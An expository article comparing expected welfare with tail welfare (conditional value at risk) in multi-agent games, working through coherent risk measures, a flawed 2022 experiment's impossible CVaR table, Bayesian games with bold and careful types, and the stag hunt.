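# Expected welfare and tail-risk-adjusted welfare in games between risk-averse agents

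## Expected welfare, tail welfare and conditional value at risk

Game theory studies situations in which several decision-makers, called players or agents, each choose how to act, and each one's payoff depends on what all of them do. Payoffs usually depend on chance too. A storm may cut the supply of power, an accident may close a road, or a borrower may default, so the same players acting in the same way can do well one day and badly the next. To judge how the group fares, we have to summarize the range of possible results in a single number.

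Most work measures a group's expected welfare, which is the expected value of the joint payoff, the sum of all the players' payoffs in one outcome. Tail welfare is the average joint payoff over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent or the worst quarter. The two measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

A player's policy is a rule for what to do in each situation it may face, and a joint policy contains one policy for each player. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) describes the Markov game, the standard model for games that unfold over time. At each step, every player acts and receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on all the players' actions. A player's payoff is the total of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

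An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better, by its own objective, by changing only its own strategy. A risk-neutral agent maximises its expected payoff, while a risk-averse agent maximises a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Replacing one kind of agent with the other can therefore change the equilibrium even when the payoffs stay the same. Theorists have mostly assumed risk-neutral agents. When Ghaemi and colleagues searched in May 2024 for work on Markov games and multi-agent learning with at least one risk-sensitive agent, only 59 papers met their criteria. Many arguments about such games also involve a planner, a real or imagined designer who chooses or judges all the players' behaviour by one measure of welfare.

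### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of a payoff over its worst share α of outcomes. At α = 0.05 it is the average over the worst 5 per cent, and at α = 1 it covers all outcomes and equals the expected value. Tail welfare is the CVaR of the joint payoff.

The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. Finance writers usually apply it to losses instead of payoffs and quote a confidence level, so their 95% corresponds to α = 0.05. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed it, with α = 0.025, as the standard for banks' internal models of market risk. It would replace value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest.

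Value at risk has two well-known faults. It doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are, and it can penalise diversification. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) illustrate the second fault with two positions that lose money in different circumstances. Suppose each has a 4 per cent probability of loss and the limit on that probability is 5 per cent. Each position passes alone, but the two together have an 8 per cent probability of loss and fail.

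CVaR became practical once Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for it that needs no prior knowledge of the threshold. For a payoff X it reads

CVaR(X) = max over η of { η − E[(η − X)⁺] / α }

where E stands for expected value and (η − X)⁺ is the shortfall of X below η, counted as zero when there is none. Think of η as an income that a player draws in advance against an uncertain payoff. If the payoff falls short of η, the player pays for the gap at a rate of 1/α per unit, and any surplus counts for nothing. Raising η by one unit brings in one unit and costs, on average, the probability of a shortfall divided by α. Raising it therefore pays until the probability of a shortfall reaches α. The best η sits at the edge of the worst share α of outcomes, and there the expression equals the average over that worst share.

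The formula also implies that CVaR can never exceed the expected value. The shortfall (η − X)⁺ is at least η − X, and dividing it by α ≤ 1 cannot make it smaller. The expression in braces is therefore at most η − E[η − X] = E[X] for every η.

Since the braces contain an ordinary expected value, a computer can search for the best policy and the best η at the same time. For a portfolio with a sample of possible returns, Rockafellar and Uryasev reduced this search to a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

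### A risky policy and a steady one

Suppose a group can follow either of two joint policies. The risky policy has four equally likely outcomes, with joint payoffs of 10, 10, 10 and −6. The steady policy always gives 4. The risky policy has a mean of 6, but its worst quarter is the −6 alone, so its tail welfare at α = 0.25 is −6. The steady policy scores 4 on both measures. A planner who maximizes expected welfare therefore picks the risky policy, while one who maximizes tail welfare picks the steady policy.

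Much depends on the tail share:

| Tail share α | CVaR, risky policy | CVaR, steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |

The steady policy has the higher CVaR for every α below two-thirds and the lower CVaR for every α above it, so a claim that one policy has the better tail must specify α. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that CVaR is continuous in α and never falls as α grows, so a small change in the tail share cannot change a policy's CVaR by much.

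In the row for α = 0.4, no set of whole outcomes has a probability of exactly 0.4, so the calculation takes all of the −6, with its probability of 0.25, and fills the remaining 0.15 with part of a 10. The result is (0.25 × −6 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.4 = 0. It would be wrong to average every payoff at or below the one at the 40 per cent mark, because that payoff is 10 and the average would include all four outcomes, giving the plain mean of 6. Acerbi and Tasche show that shortcuts of this kind jump as α changes and can penalise diversification, just as value at risk does. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed that no single payoff had positive probability. A later article, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the measure to cases where some do, as is usual when a model has a finite list of scenarios.

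When the probabilities are unknown, the natural estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst share α of a sample. Acerbi and Tasche proved that this estimate converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows. At α = 0.05, however, the estimate uses only fifty of every thousand trial runs, which is one reason agents have difficulty learning from CVaR during training.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a wider class. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, put forward four properties that a sensible measure of risk ought to have and gave the name "coherent" to the measures that have them all. Gerard, Leclere and Philpott (2017), in *On risk averse competitive equilibrium*, state the four in a form that suits payoffs:

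- Monotonicity: if one payoff is at least as high as another in every outcome, its value is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a sure amount to a payoff adds the same amount to its value.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every payoff doubles the value, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Concavity: a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their separate values, so diversifying never hurts.

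Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of these. Föllmer and Weber point out that under a coherent measure an acceptable position remains acceptable at any multiple of its size, which they find questionable in finance. A gamble whose losses a firm can easily absorb at a stake of ten thousand may ruin it at ten million. Many researchers accept the property anyway, partly because it is mathematically useful.

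Subject to a technical continuity condition, every coherent measure can also be described as the lowest expected value that a payoff can have over some fixed set of probability distributions. For CVaR, as Föllmer and Weber set out, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its stated probability. At α = 0.25 this factor is 4, so the probability of the −6 in the risky policy above can rise from one quarter to one, and the lowest expected value is −6. At α = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the worst distribution puts one half on the −6 and one half on a 10, which gives 2, as in the table.

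This worst-distribution form gives a reason to use CVaR that has little to do with a preference for caution. If a planner suspects that outcomes may be up to 1/α times as likely as stated, CVaR is the lowest expected welfare consistent with that suspicion.

Two other risk penalties are common in the literature on games. A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It penalises outcomes above the mean as well as those below it, and it can break monotonicity. For example, with a multiple of 0.5, a sure payoff of 0 scores higher than an even chance of 0 or 10. The entropic risk measure, −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)], is close to the expected value when γ is near zero and approaches the worst outcome as γ grows. It is not positively homogeneous.

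### The tail of the sum and the sum of the tails

A planner can apply CVaR in two ways when there are several players. Tail welfare is the CVaR of the players' total payoff. Summed individual CVaR is each player's CVaR, added together.

Tail welfare can differ greatly from the sum of the players' CVaRs. For example, if a fair coin decides which of two players gets 8 and which gets 0, the joint payoff is always 8, so tail welfare is 8 at every α. But at α = 0.5, each player's CVaR is 0, because the worst half of that player's outcomes is a payoff of 0. The sum of the CVaRs is therefore also 0.

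Tail welfare is never lower than the summed individual CVaR at the same α. In the worst-distribution form, tail welfare uses the one distribution that is worst for the total, while the summed individual CVaR uses a separate worst distribution for each player, and these may be incompatible. In the coin toss, one player's worst distribution makes heads certain and the other's makes tails certain, which no single distribution can do. The same reasoning applies to every coherent measure, provided that all the players use the same one. For CVaR, the two figures are equal exactly when the players share their worst outcomes, a pattern that Han and colleagues call concentration.

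Gerard and colleagues consider a planner who looks after a producer and a consumer of electricity. They note that a risk-averse planner could use either the risk measure of total welfare or the sum of the two agents' risk measures, and has no natural criterion like the one in the risk-neutral case. The choice doesn't arise with expected values, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values.

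A few variations on the coin toss bring out what is at stake, all at α = 0.5:

| Arrangement for two players | Expected welfare | Tail welfare | Summed individual CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides who gets 8 and who gets 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The same player always gets 8, the other 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A coin gives both players 8 or both 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Each player gets 3 for certain | 6 | 6 | 6 |

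Summed individual CVaR is much higher when the same player always gets the 8 than when a coin toss decides who gets it. This is awkward for anyone who considers a coin toss the fair way to allocate something indivisible. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, treat it as a real drawback of random assignment. They identify a family of measures, including CVaR, the variance penalty and the entropic measure, for which a side payment agreed before the toss can remove that drawback. In the coin toss, the winner would pay the loser 4.

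Summed individual CVaR also gives the same score to a toss that leaves one player with nothing and a toss that can leave both with nothing. Tail welfare distinguishes the two, which is a strong advantage where joint collapse is the main worry. Its weakness is that it ignores who bears the loss. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), which studies a planner who assigns people to treatments, presents a related indifference as a virtue, arguing that the planner's risk measure should depend on how welfare is distributed over outcomes and not on which people receive it. That seems right if the winners can compensate the losers, or if only the total matters, as with the power that reaches a city. If each player must bear its own worst outcomes, summed individual CVaR is closer to what the players care about.

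Risk-averse agents in a game act on the individual version because each considers its own payoff. In *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026), for example, each agent has its own loss, source of uncertainty and tail share, and hence its own CVaR. A group of such agents may have poor tail welfare even if every member is careful.

### Reversed rankings and the mean-CVaR frontier

Suppose a planner compares two joint policies from the same set of available policies, one with the highest expected welfare and one with the highest tail welfare. By definition, each does at least as well as the other on the measure it maximizes, in any game. So when an experiment finds that policies trained for expected welfare or tail welfare do better on the measure they were trained for, the result confirms little more than that the training worked.

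The size of the trade-off is more informative than the reversal in ranking. In the example with 10, 10, 10 and −6, moving to the steady policy lowers the mean by 2 units and raises CVaR at α = 0.25 by 10. Most people would at least consider that trade-off. Hardly anyone would if CVaR rose by only a tenth of a unit, though the ranking would still reverse. In *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues (2024) assume that where chance has a large influence on results, a designer may prefer policies that improve the worst cases while lowering the average.

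A policy lies on the mean-CVaR frontier if no other available policy does better on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other. Han and colleagues describe two standard ways of finding such policies. One maximises the mean subject to a limit on risk, and the other minimises risk subject to a floor on the mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev used the second for a portfolio of large American shares, small-company shares and long-term government bonds, with a required average return of 1.1 per cent a month. Repeating this with different floors traces out the frontier.

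Their test case also shows that CVaR does not always add anything to variance. They modelled returns with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and proved that the portfolio with the best CVaR is then the same as the one with the smallest variance, as long as the floor on the mean binds and α is at most one half. CVaR is more useful when payoffs are lopsided, with many decent outcomes and a few terrible ones.

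A planner can also fold both measures into one objective,

(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR

with a weight w between 0 and 1. For the risky policy at α = 0.25 this comes to 6 − 12w, against 4 for the steady policy, so the planner switches to the steady policy once w passes one-sixth. The mixture is itself a coherent risk measure. It also repairs a defect of pure CVaR, which ignores everything outside the tail: at α = 0.25, the outcomes 10, 10, 10 and −6 have the same CVaR as a certain −6. Any w below 1 separates them.

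However, the mixed objective can miss parts of the frontier. A third policy with equally likely joint payoffs of 8, 7, 7 and −2 has a mean of 5 and a CVaR of −2. Neither of the other two policies beats it on both measures. Its mixed score is 5 − 7w, which exceeds the risky policy's score only when w is above one-fifth and the steady policy's only when w is below one-seventh. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a planner who maximises the mixed score would never choose this policy, whatever the value of w. A planner who maximises the mean among policies with a CVaR of at least −2 would choose it.

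Han and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a reason to use the mean and the CVaR and no other numbers. For a fixed tail share α, the theorem makes two assumptions about how a regulator judges the risk of a portfolio. The first is that, given how each part behaves on its own, the regulator always considers the portfolio at least as risky when the parts have their worst outcomes together as under any other arrangement. The second is that the regulator never counts a higher loss as less risky. Under these assumptions, the regulator's judgment can depend only on the mean and the CVaR. The first assumption is stronger than it looks, because it rules out any special concern for the very worst outcomes inside the tail. For example, a tail made up of −6 throughout and a tail split evenly between −2 and −10 have to count as equally bad. Someone who particularly fears the −10 needs a smaller α or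 a different measure.

The discussion of the frontier so far assumes a planner who sets every player's behaviour. In a game each agent controls only its own policy, and the guarantee is much weaker: at an equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can by its own measure, given what the others do. If either player can call off the earlier coin toss for 8 or 0, leaving each with 3, two risk-neutral players let the toss go ahead because an average of 4 is better than 3. A risk-averse player with α = 0.5 compares a CVaR of 0 with a sure 3 and calls it off. The joint payoff then drops from 8 to 6 in every outcome, so expected welfare and tail welfare both fall. In other games, caution by each agent can raise both.

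## Random two-player games: the experiment that reported the reversal

An early experiment on risk-averse learning in games seemed to show that expected welfare and tail welfare ranked the same agents in opposite orders. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, generated 100 random two-player games and trained the players either for expected payoff or for CVaR at α = 0.25. With their main training method, the players trained for expected payoff scored 6.01 on the mean and −9.40 on CVaR, while those trained for CVaR scored −4.21 and 23.73.

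The second pair of numbers is impossible, because the average over the worst quarter of outcomes cannot be higher than the average over all of them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the reversal. Its design is still useful, since players in real games often don't know whom they are facing. A small example with a similar design does produce a reversal.

### Games in which players have hidden types

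In a Bayesian game, each player has some private information, called its type, that affects the payoffs. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, use the example of firms that compete on price, where each firm knows its own costs better than its rivals' costs. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy. The idea goes back to work by John Harsanyi in 1967.

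Theorists distinguish three stages by what the players know. At the ex-ante stage, players know only how likely each combination of types is. At the interim stage, each player knows its own type but not the others'. At the ex-post stage, every player knows all the types. A risk-neutral player can plan at either of the first two stages and reach the same actions, but a player that maximises CVaR can reach different ones, as the example at the end of this section shows.

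Eriksson (2023), in *Robustness During Learning, Interaction and Adaptation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the model behind the experiment. Each player has K possible types, with a separate reward function and a separate policy for each. The game moves through a series of states, as any Markov game does, and a prior known to both players gives the probability of every type pair. If the first player has type j and the second has type k, the first player's payoff is

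U₁(j, k) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. There are K² such numbers for each player, one for each type pair. A risk-neutral player maximises their mean, weighted by the prior, and a risk-averse player maximises their CVaR. With two equally likely, independent types per player there are four equally likely pairs, so CVaR at α = 0.25 is the payoff in the worst pair.

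The expected value inside the formula averages out all the randomness that remains once the types are fixed, so a type pair that yields 4 for certain counts the same as one that yields 0 or 8 on a coin toss. The players are therefore risk-averse about whom they meet but risk-neutral about everything else. A CVaR computed this way can overstate tail welfare but not understate it, because averaging can hide the worst outcomes.

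Eriksson and colleagues chose this focus because earlier work on stochastic games had mostly studied the risk from random transitions and actions. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) had already argued for a similar focus with a single agent in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In their view, systems such as self-driving cars operate in nearly deterministic surroundings, and most of the uncertainty is epistemic (from missing information) rather than aleatory (from inherent randomness).

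Hidden types are not clearly aleatory or epistemic. A driver who meets a new stranger at every junction will learn from experience how common reckless people are, but not whether the next one is reckless. Tao and Xu therefore treat a rival's type as aleatory and reserve "epistemic" for doubt about how common each type is. The distinction affects how long an agent stays cautious. An agent that is averse only to epistemic risk becomes risk-neutral as it learns its environment, whereas an agent that is averse to unknown types stays cautious for as long as it keeps meeting strangers.

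### Four ways of choosing the policies

The experiment compared four methods, each in a risk-neutral version and a risk-sensitive version marked RS. Three are gradient methods, which represent a policy as a list of adjustable numbers and repeatedly shift those numbers a little in the direction that most improves some objective.

**Iterated best response (IBR)** trains one player at a time. The first player's policies train on that player's own objective until they stop improving, while the second player's policies stay fixed. The second player then trains against the result, and the two keep alternating. If both eventually stop changing, neither can gain from a small change to its own policies, which is the condition for a local equilibrium. But they may never settle. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so each player's best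 response gives the other a reason to switch faces, and the training cycles.

**Fictitious play (FP)** also trains the players in turn, but against a running average of the other's past policies instead of the latest one. This smooths out sudden swings. Eriksson describes both players as responding to averages, but in the thesis's pseudocode only the second player does.

**Dual ascent policy gradient (DAPG)** updates all of both players' policies at the same time, in the direction that increases the sum of the two players' objectives. In DAPG, that sum is expected welfare, the total of the two expected payoffs. In RS-DAPG, it is summed individual CVaR.

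DAPG is closer to a planner than to a pair of separate agents. A player trained with it gives up some of its own payoff whenever the other gains more, so the resulting policies need not be an equilibrium. Comparing DAPG with RS-DAPG therefore means comparing two planners with different goals. Evidence about risk-averse agents that each pursue their own payoff would have to come from RS-IBR and RS-FP.

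**Multi-MDP backward induction (MMBI)** is a planning method and serves as a baseline. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov game with only one player. Once the other player's policies are fixed, each combination of types presents the planner with a different MDP, and the planner doesn't know which one it is in. The method then repeats three steps until the values settle:

1. In every MDP, compute the value of each action in each state, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow.
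2. In each state, average these values over the MDPs, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the action with the highest average.
3. Set the value of the state in each MDP to the value that the chosen action has there.

The second step chooses one action for all the MDPs, because the planner can't tell them apart. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis make this step risk-sensitive by passing each value x through exp(βx)/β before averaging. A negative β makes the planner risk-averse. For example, with β = −0.5 and two equally likely MDPs, the planner prefers an action worth 4 in both to an action worth 0 in one and 10 in the other, even though the second has the higher mean. In a grid-world test with about 100 runs, however, they found that the risk-averse and risk-neutral planners behaved almost identically.

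### The reported scores

Eriksson and colleagues first tested the methods on social welfare. They scored each method on the mean across the two players, which is half the joint payoff. Doubling every figure would convert the scores to joint payoffs without changing any comparison. The two DAPG rows are the ones that appear to show a reversal:

| Method | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPG | 6.01 | −9.40 |
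| RS-DAPG | −4.21 | 23.73 |

Eriksson defines CVaR over the worst outcomes, as is usual for payoffs, so its average over 100 games can't exceed the mean. Yet the reported CVaR is higher than the mean for RS-DAPG, RS-IBR, RS-FP and RS-MMBI.

A sign error can't explain the table, because no choice of signs for the two columns makes both rows possible, whichever tail the CVaR is meant to cover. The natural correction is to reverse the sign of the CVaR column, since Ghaemi and colleagues, for instance, define CVaR for losses, where the bad tail is the upper one. That turns RS-DAPG's 23.73 into −23.73, which is possible with a mean of −4.21, but it also turns DAPG's −9.40 into 9.40, which is impossible with a mean of 6.01. A scaling error can't explain the table either, because multiplying by a positive number would leave RS-DAPG with a positive CVaR and a negative mean.

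The surrounding work contains mixed conventions. Eriksson's thesis lists the axioms for coherent risk measures in the form that suits losses, where the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, but its algorithms for games are designed to increase the risk measure, as one would for payoffs. In the 2019 paper, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define CVaR in one line as an average over models at or below a threshold, and in the next line integrate over the models at or above it. These inconsistencies make a similar fault in the experiment's code plausible, but they don't prove there was one.

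If the DAPG row is correct and something went wrong only in the risk-sensitive rows, three simple slips would each make RS-DAPG's row possible:

| Supposed slip in RS-DAPG's row | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.25 | Compared with DAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CVaR has the wrong sign | −4.21 | −23.73 | worse on both |
| The CVaR covers the best quarter | −4.21 | −13.52 or lower | worse on both |
| The two columns are exchanged | 23.73 | −4.21 | better on both |

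The −13.52 follows from the other two numbers. If the best quarter averages 23.73 and the overall average is −4.21, the remaining three-quarters must average −13.52, so the worst quarter can average at most that.

The same figures could therefore mean that training for CVaR made everything worse or that it made everything better. None of the three repairs gives the reversal that the printed table seems to show. The second repair is perhaps the most natural, since a learner that maximised its best quarter of outcomes by mistake would gamble, which could well produce a high upper tail and a low mean. The third would require DAPG, which trains directly for the mean, to have reached a far lower mean than another method did. Only the code or the payoffs for the individual type pairs could settle the matter.

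If the mean column is sound, training for CVaR lowered the average payoff by 10.22, a large drop. Its effect on the tail is unknown. The paper's conclusion that RS-DAPG outperforms its competitors on social welfare depends on the faulty column, and the experiment shouldn't count as evidence for or against caution.

No one appears to have corrected the table. The Chalmers University of Technology record for the paper, last updated in September 2023, still lists it as a preprint, with no correction or code. Eriksson's thesis, which reports that a 2022 workshop accepted the paper, restates the method in its fourth chapter but gives no scores. Ghaemi and colleagues do not discuss the experiment in their review of CVaR studies, and no independent replication appears to exist. Rerunning the experiment should be fairly easy because the methods are simple and the games are random. A rerun would only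 need to record the payoff of every type pair, since anyone could compute both columns from those payoffs.

A rerun would also have to address a mismatch between training and scoring. RS-DAPG trains on the sum of individual CVaRs, but the table scores it on the CVaR of the average payoff, which is half of tail welfare. Suppose one joint policy gives one player 8 and the other 0, with their types deciding who gets which, as the coin did in the earlier example, while another policy always gives both players 1. The training objective is higher for the second policy, whose individual CVaRs add up to 2 instead of 0, but the second policy scores 1 in the table's measure and the first scores 4. Even a correct implementation of RS-DAPG could therefore score poorly in the table.

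### A reversal with bold and careful types

One can easily build a small game of this kind in which the two measures disagree. Each of two players has two equally likely types, drawn independently, and each type chooses between acting boldly and acting carefully. If both players are bold, the joint payoff is 12 when both have their first type, 8 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. If either player is careful, the joint payoff is 3. The players share the joint payoff equally, so they have the same worst outcomes and the sum of their individual CVaRs equals tail welfare.

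| Joint policy | Joint payoff in the four type pairs | Expected welfare | Tail welfare, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every type is bold | 12, 8, 8, 0 | 7 | 0 |
| One player's second type is careful | 12, 8, 3, 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Both players' second types are careful | 12, 3, 3, 3 | 5.25 | 3 |
| Every type is careful | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first policy has the highest expected welfare. No policy can have tail welfare above 3, because two players of the second type together never produce more than that. The first two rows show a real reversal. Moving from the first to the second is an attractive trade, since the group loses 0.5 on average but its worst case rises from 0 to 3.

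The last three rows have the same tail welfare, though expected welfare falls from 6.5 to 3. At α = 0.25, CVaR depends only on the worst of the four type pairs, so it is the same whether the first pair yields 12 or 3. A planner that maximises CVaR alone is indifferent between the second policy and the last, and may give up more than half of the average payoff without improving tail welfare.

A gradient method can run into this problem in an ordinary training run. Suppose every type starts out bold half the time, with each player choosing independently. The joint payoffs in the four pairs then average 5.25, 4.25, 4.25 and 2.25, for a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 2.25. The pair of second types remains the worst throughout, so the CVaR rises only when second types become more careful. The first types' behaviour doesn't affect the CVaR, so training leaves them bold half the time. When both second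 types are fully careful, the payoffs are 5.25, 3, 3 and 3. The CVaR has reached its maximum of 3, but the mean has dropped to about 3.56, even though a policy with the same CVaR and a mean of 6.5 was available. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis saw something that may be related in a single-agent option-pricing test, where they judged the policy trained on CVaR overly cautious.

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, address this problem for a single agent. They show that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and they propose choosing the one with the highest expected value. On four test problems, their algorithm kept the optimal CVaR and achieved a better average than the leading existing method. In the game above, their rule selects the policy in which only one player's second type is careful. Maximizing a weighted sum of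 the mean and the CVaR would select the same policy in this game if the weight on CVaR is above one-seventh and below one.

The same indifference can make a player's preferences differ between the ex-ante and interim stages. Suppose the second player is always bold, and the first player has just learned that it is of its first type. Acting boldly will yield a joint payoff of 12 or 8, and acting carefully will yield 3, so boldness is better whatever the other player's type. Before learning its type, a player that maximised CVaR over all four type pairs would have been indifferent between plans that made this type bold or careful, provided that its second type was careful. It could therefore commit to a plan that it would want to abandon as soon as it learned its type.

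Tao and Xu identify a condition that rules this out for a player that uses one risk measure for its rivals' types and another for its own. The measure for its own type must be strictly monotonic, which means that it always improves when some outcomes with positive probability improve and none get worse. The expected value has this property, but CVaR with α below 1 does not. Under this condition and some standard assumptions about the game, the ex-ante and interim equilibria coincide, except possibly for types with zero probability. For example, a player could apply CVaR to its rival's type and take the expected value over its own. In the case just described, that player would plan to be bold when it has its first type.

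This is only a partial remedy. If the second player's second type is careful, the first player's worst case is 3 whatever it does, and CVaR over the rival's type again gives bold and careful the same value. Tao and Xu also describe a different approach by Liu (2026), in which players start from one risk measure over all the types together, as in the 2022 experiment, and then revise their attitudes to risk in a specific way after learning their own types. Under suitable conditions, the two stages agree.

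One careful type is enough to protect the group, and a planner can choose exactly one. If separate agents each take the precaution, expected welfare falls from 6.5 to 5.25 and tail welfare stays at 3. Having every type be careful is also an equilibrium, even for risk-neutral players. When one player is always careful, the joint payoff is 3 whatever the other does, so neither player can raise it by becoming bold alone.

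## The stag hunt: cautious agents abandon cooperation

The stag hunt is the standard model of games in which players can get stuck playing cautiously, as they could in the example with bold and careful types. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* traces the story to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*.

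Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, use payoffs that make a failed stag hunt expensive. Each cell gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | −5 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 2 |

If both hunt stag, the joint payoff is 10 and neither wants to switch. If both hunt hare, the joint payoff is only 4, but this is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone gets −5 instead of 2. The payoffs are not random, so a hunter's only risk comes from its partner's choice.

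### How much trust a hunter needs

Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The expected payoff from hunting stag is then 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5. A risk-neutral hunter prefers this to the payoff of 2 from hunting hare only when q is above 0.70.

A hunter that maximises CVaR needs more. If the partner's chance of hunting hare, 1 − q, is at least α, the worst share α of outcomes consists entirely of −5. If it is smaller, the tail contains every −5 and some 5s to fill the remaining space:

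CVaR = [ −5(1 − q) + 5(α − (1 − q)) ] / α = 5 − 10(1 − q)/α

This is at least 2 when 1 − q is at most 0.3α, so the hunter needs a trust of at least 1 − 0.3α.

| Tail share α | Trust needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 |

The range of beliefs that support stag hunting is 0.3α wide, so it shrinks in proportion to the tail share. At α = 0.25, it is a quarter as wide as for a risk-neutral hunter.

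### What occasional slips do to each measure

Suppose both hunters set out to hunt stag, but each independently slips and goes after a hare 10 per cent of the time. The joint payoff is 10 if neither slips, −3 if one does and 4 if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so expected welfare is 7.6. The worst quarter of hunts consists of the 19 per cent with a slip and another 6 per cent worth 10. Tail welfare is therefore (0.18 × −3 + 0.01 × 4 + 0.06 × 10) / 0.25 = 0.4.

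| Joint policy | Expected welfare | Tail welfare, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, 5% slips | 8.75 | 5.0 |
| Stag, 10% slips | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Stag, 20% slips | 5.6 | −3 |
| Stag, 30% slips | 4 | −3 |
| Hare | 4 | 4 |

When agents slip 10 per cent of the time, switching from stag to hare lowers the pair's expected welfare by 3.6 and raises its tail welfare, the average over the worst quarter of outcomes, by the same amount. CVaR agents with α = 0.25 make this switch because each needs the other to hunt stag with a probability of at least 92.5 per cent, and slips reduce that probability to 90 per cent.

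With 5 per cent slips, hunting stag is better on both measures, and CVaR agents that already do it will continue. But other CVaR agents may never start. Suppose each agent is initially 80 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag. Risk-neutral agents hunt stag, see their partners do the same 95 per cent of the time, and grow more confident. CVaR agents hunt hare, see their partners do the same, and grow less confident. Although each CVaR agent responds correctly to its own beliefs, their caution leaves them with 4 on both measures, when stag would have given them an average of 8.75 and a CVaR of 5.0.

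The gap between individual and joint risk does not explain this failure. At slip rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the two hunters have their worst quarter of outcomes in the same hunts, so their individual CVaRs add up exactly to tail welfare. If a hunter counts its own slips as well as its partner's, individual CVaR and tail welfare both favour hare once the slip rate passes about 6 per cent, whereas expected welfare favours stag up to 30 per cent.

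### Where populations and trained agents settle

Starting beliefs matter less over a very long run, because occasional mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium to the other. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, model a population whose members meet in random pairs and reconsider their actions one at a time. Except for rare mistakes, each member picks the action that ranks best under its risk measure, given the current share of stag hunters. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave.

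With 100 risk-neutral hunters and a threshold of 0.70, it takes 30 mistakes to break up universal stag hunting and 70 to break up universal hare hunting. So even risk-neutral hunters end up hunting hare in this game. Caution makes stag hunting more fragile. If the hunters use CVaR at α = 0.25, 8 mistakes are enough to break it up.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove their results for the entropic risk measure, and they let its parameter take either sign to cover risk-seeking as well as risk aversion. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other is safer, a large enough population settles on the safer one below a critical value of the parameter and on the higher-payoff one above it. For payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the switch happens when hunters value an even chance of 5 or −5 as highly as a sure 2, which requires considerable risk-seeking. If the same equilibrium has the higher payoff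 and is safer, attitudes to risk don't affect which equilibrium the population settles on.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found a similar pattern in training. Their two agents moved around a 9 × 9 grid and collected resources before facing each other in a milder stag hunt, which paid 4 each for joint stag, 2 for hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare with returns near 20. (The experiments treat low values of the risk parameter as the cautious ones, although the paper's formula for entropic risk implies the opposite.)

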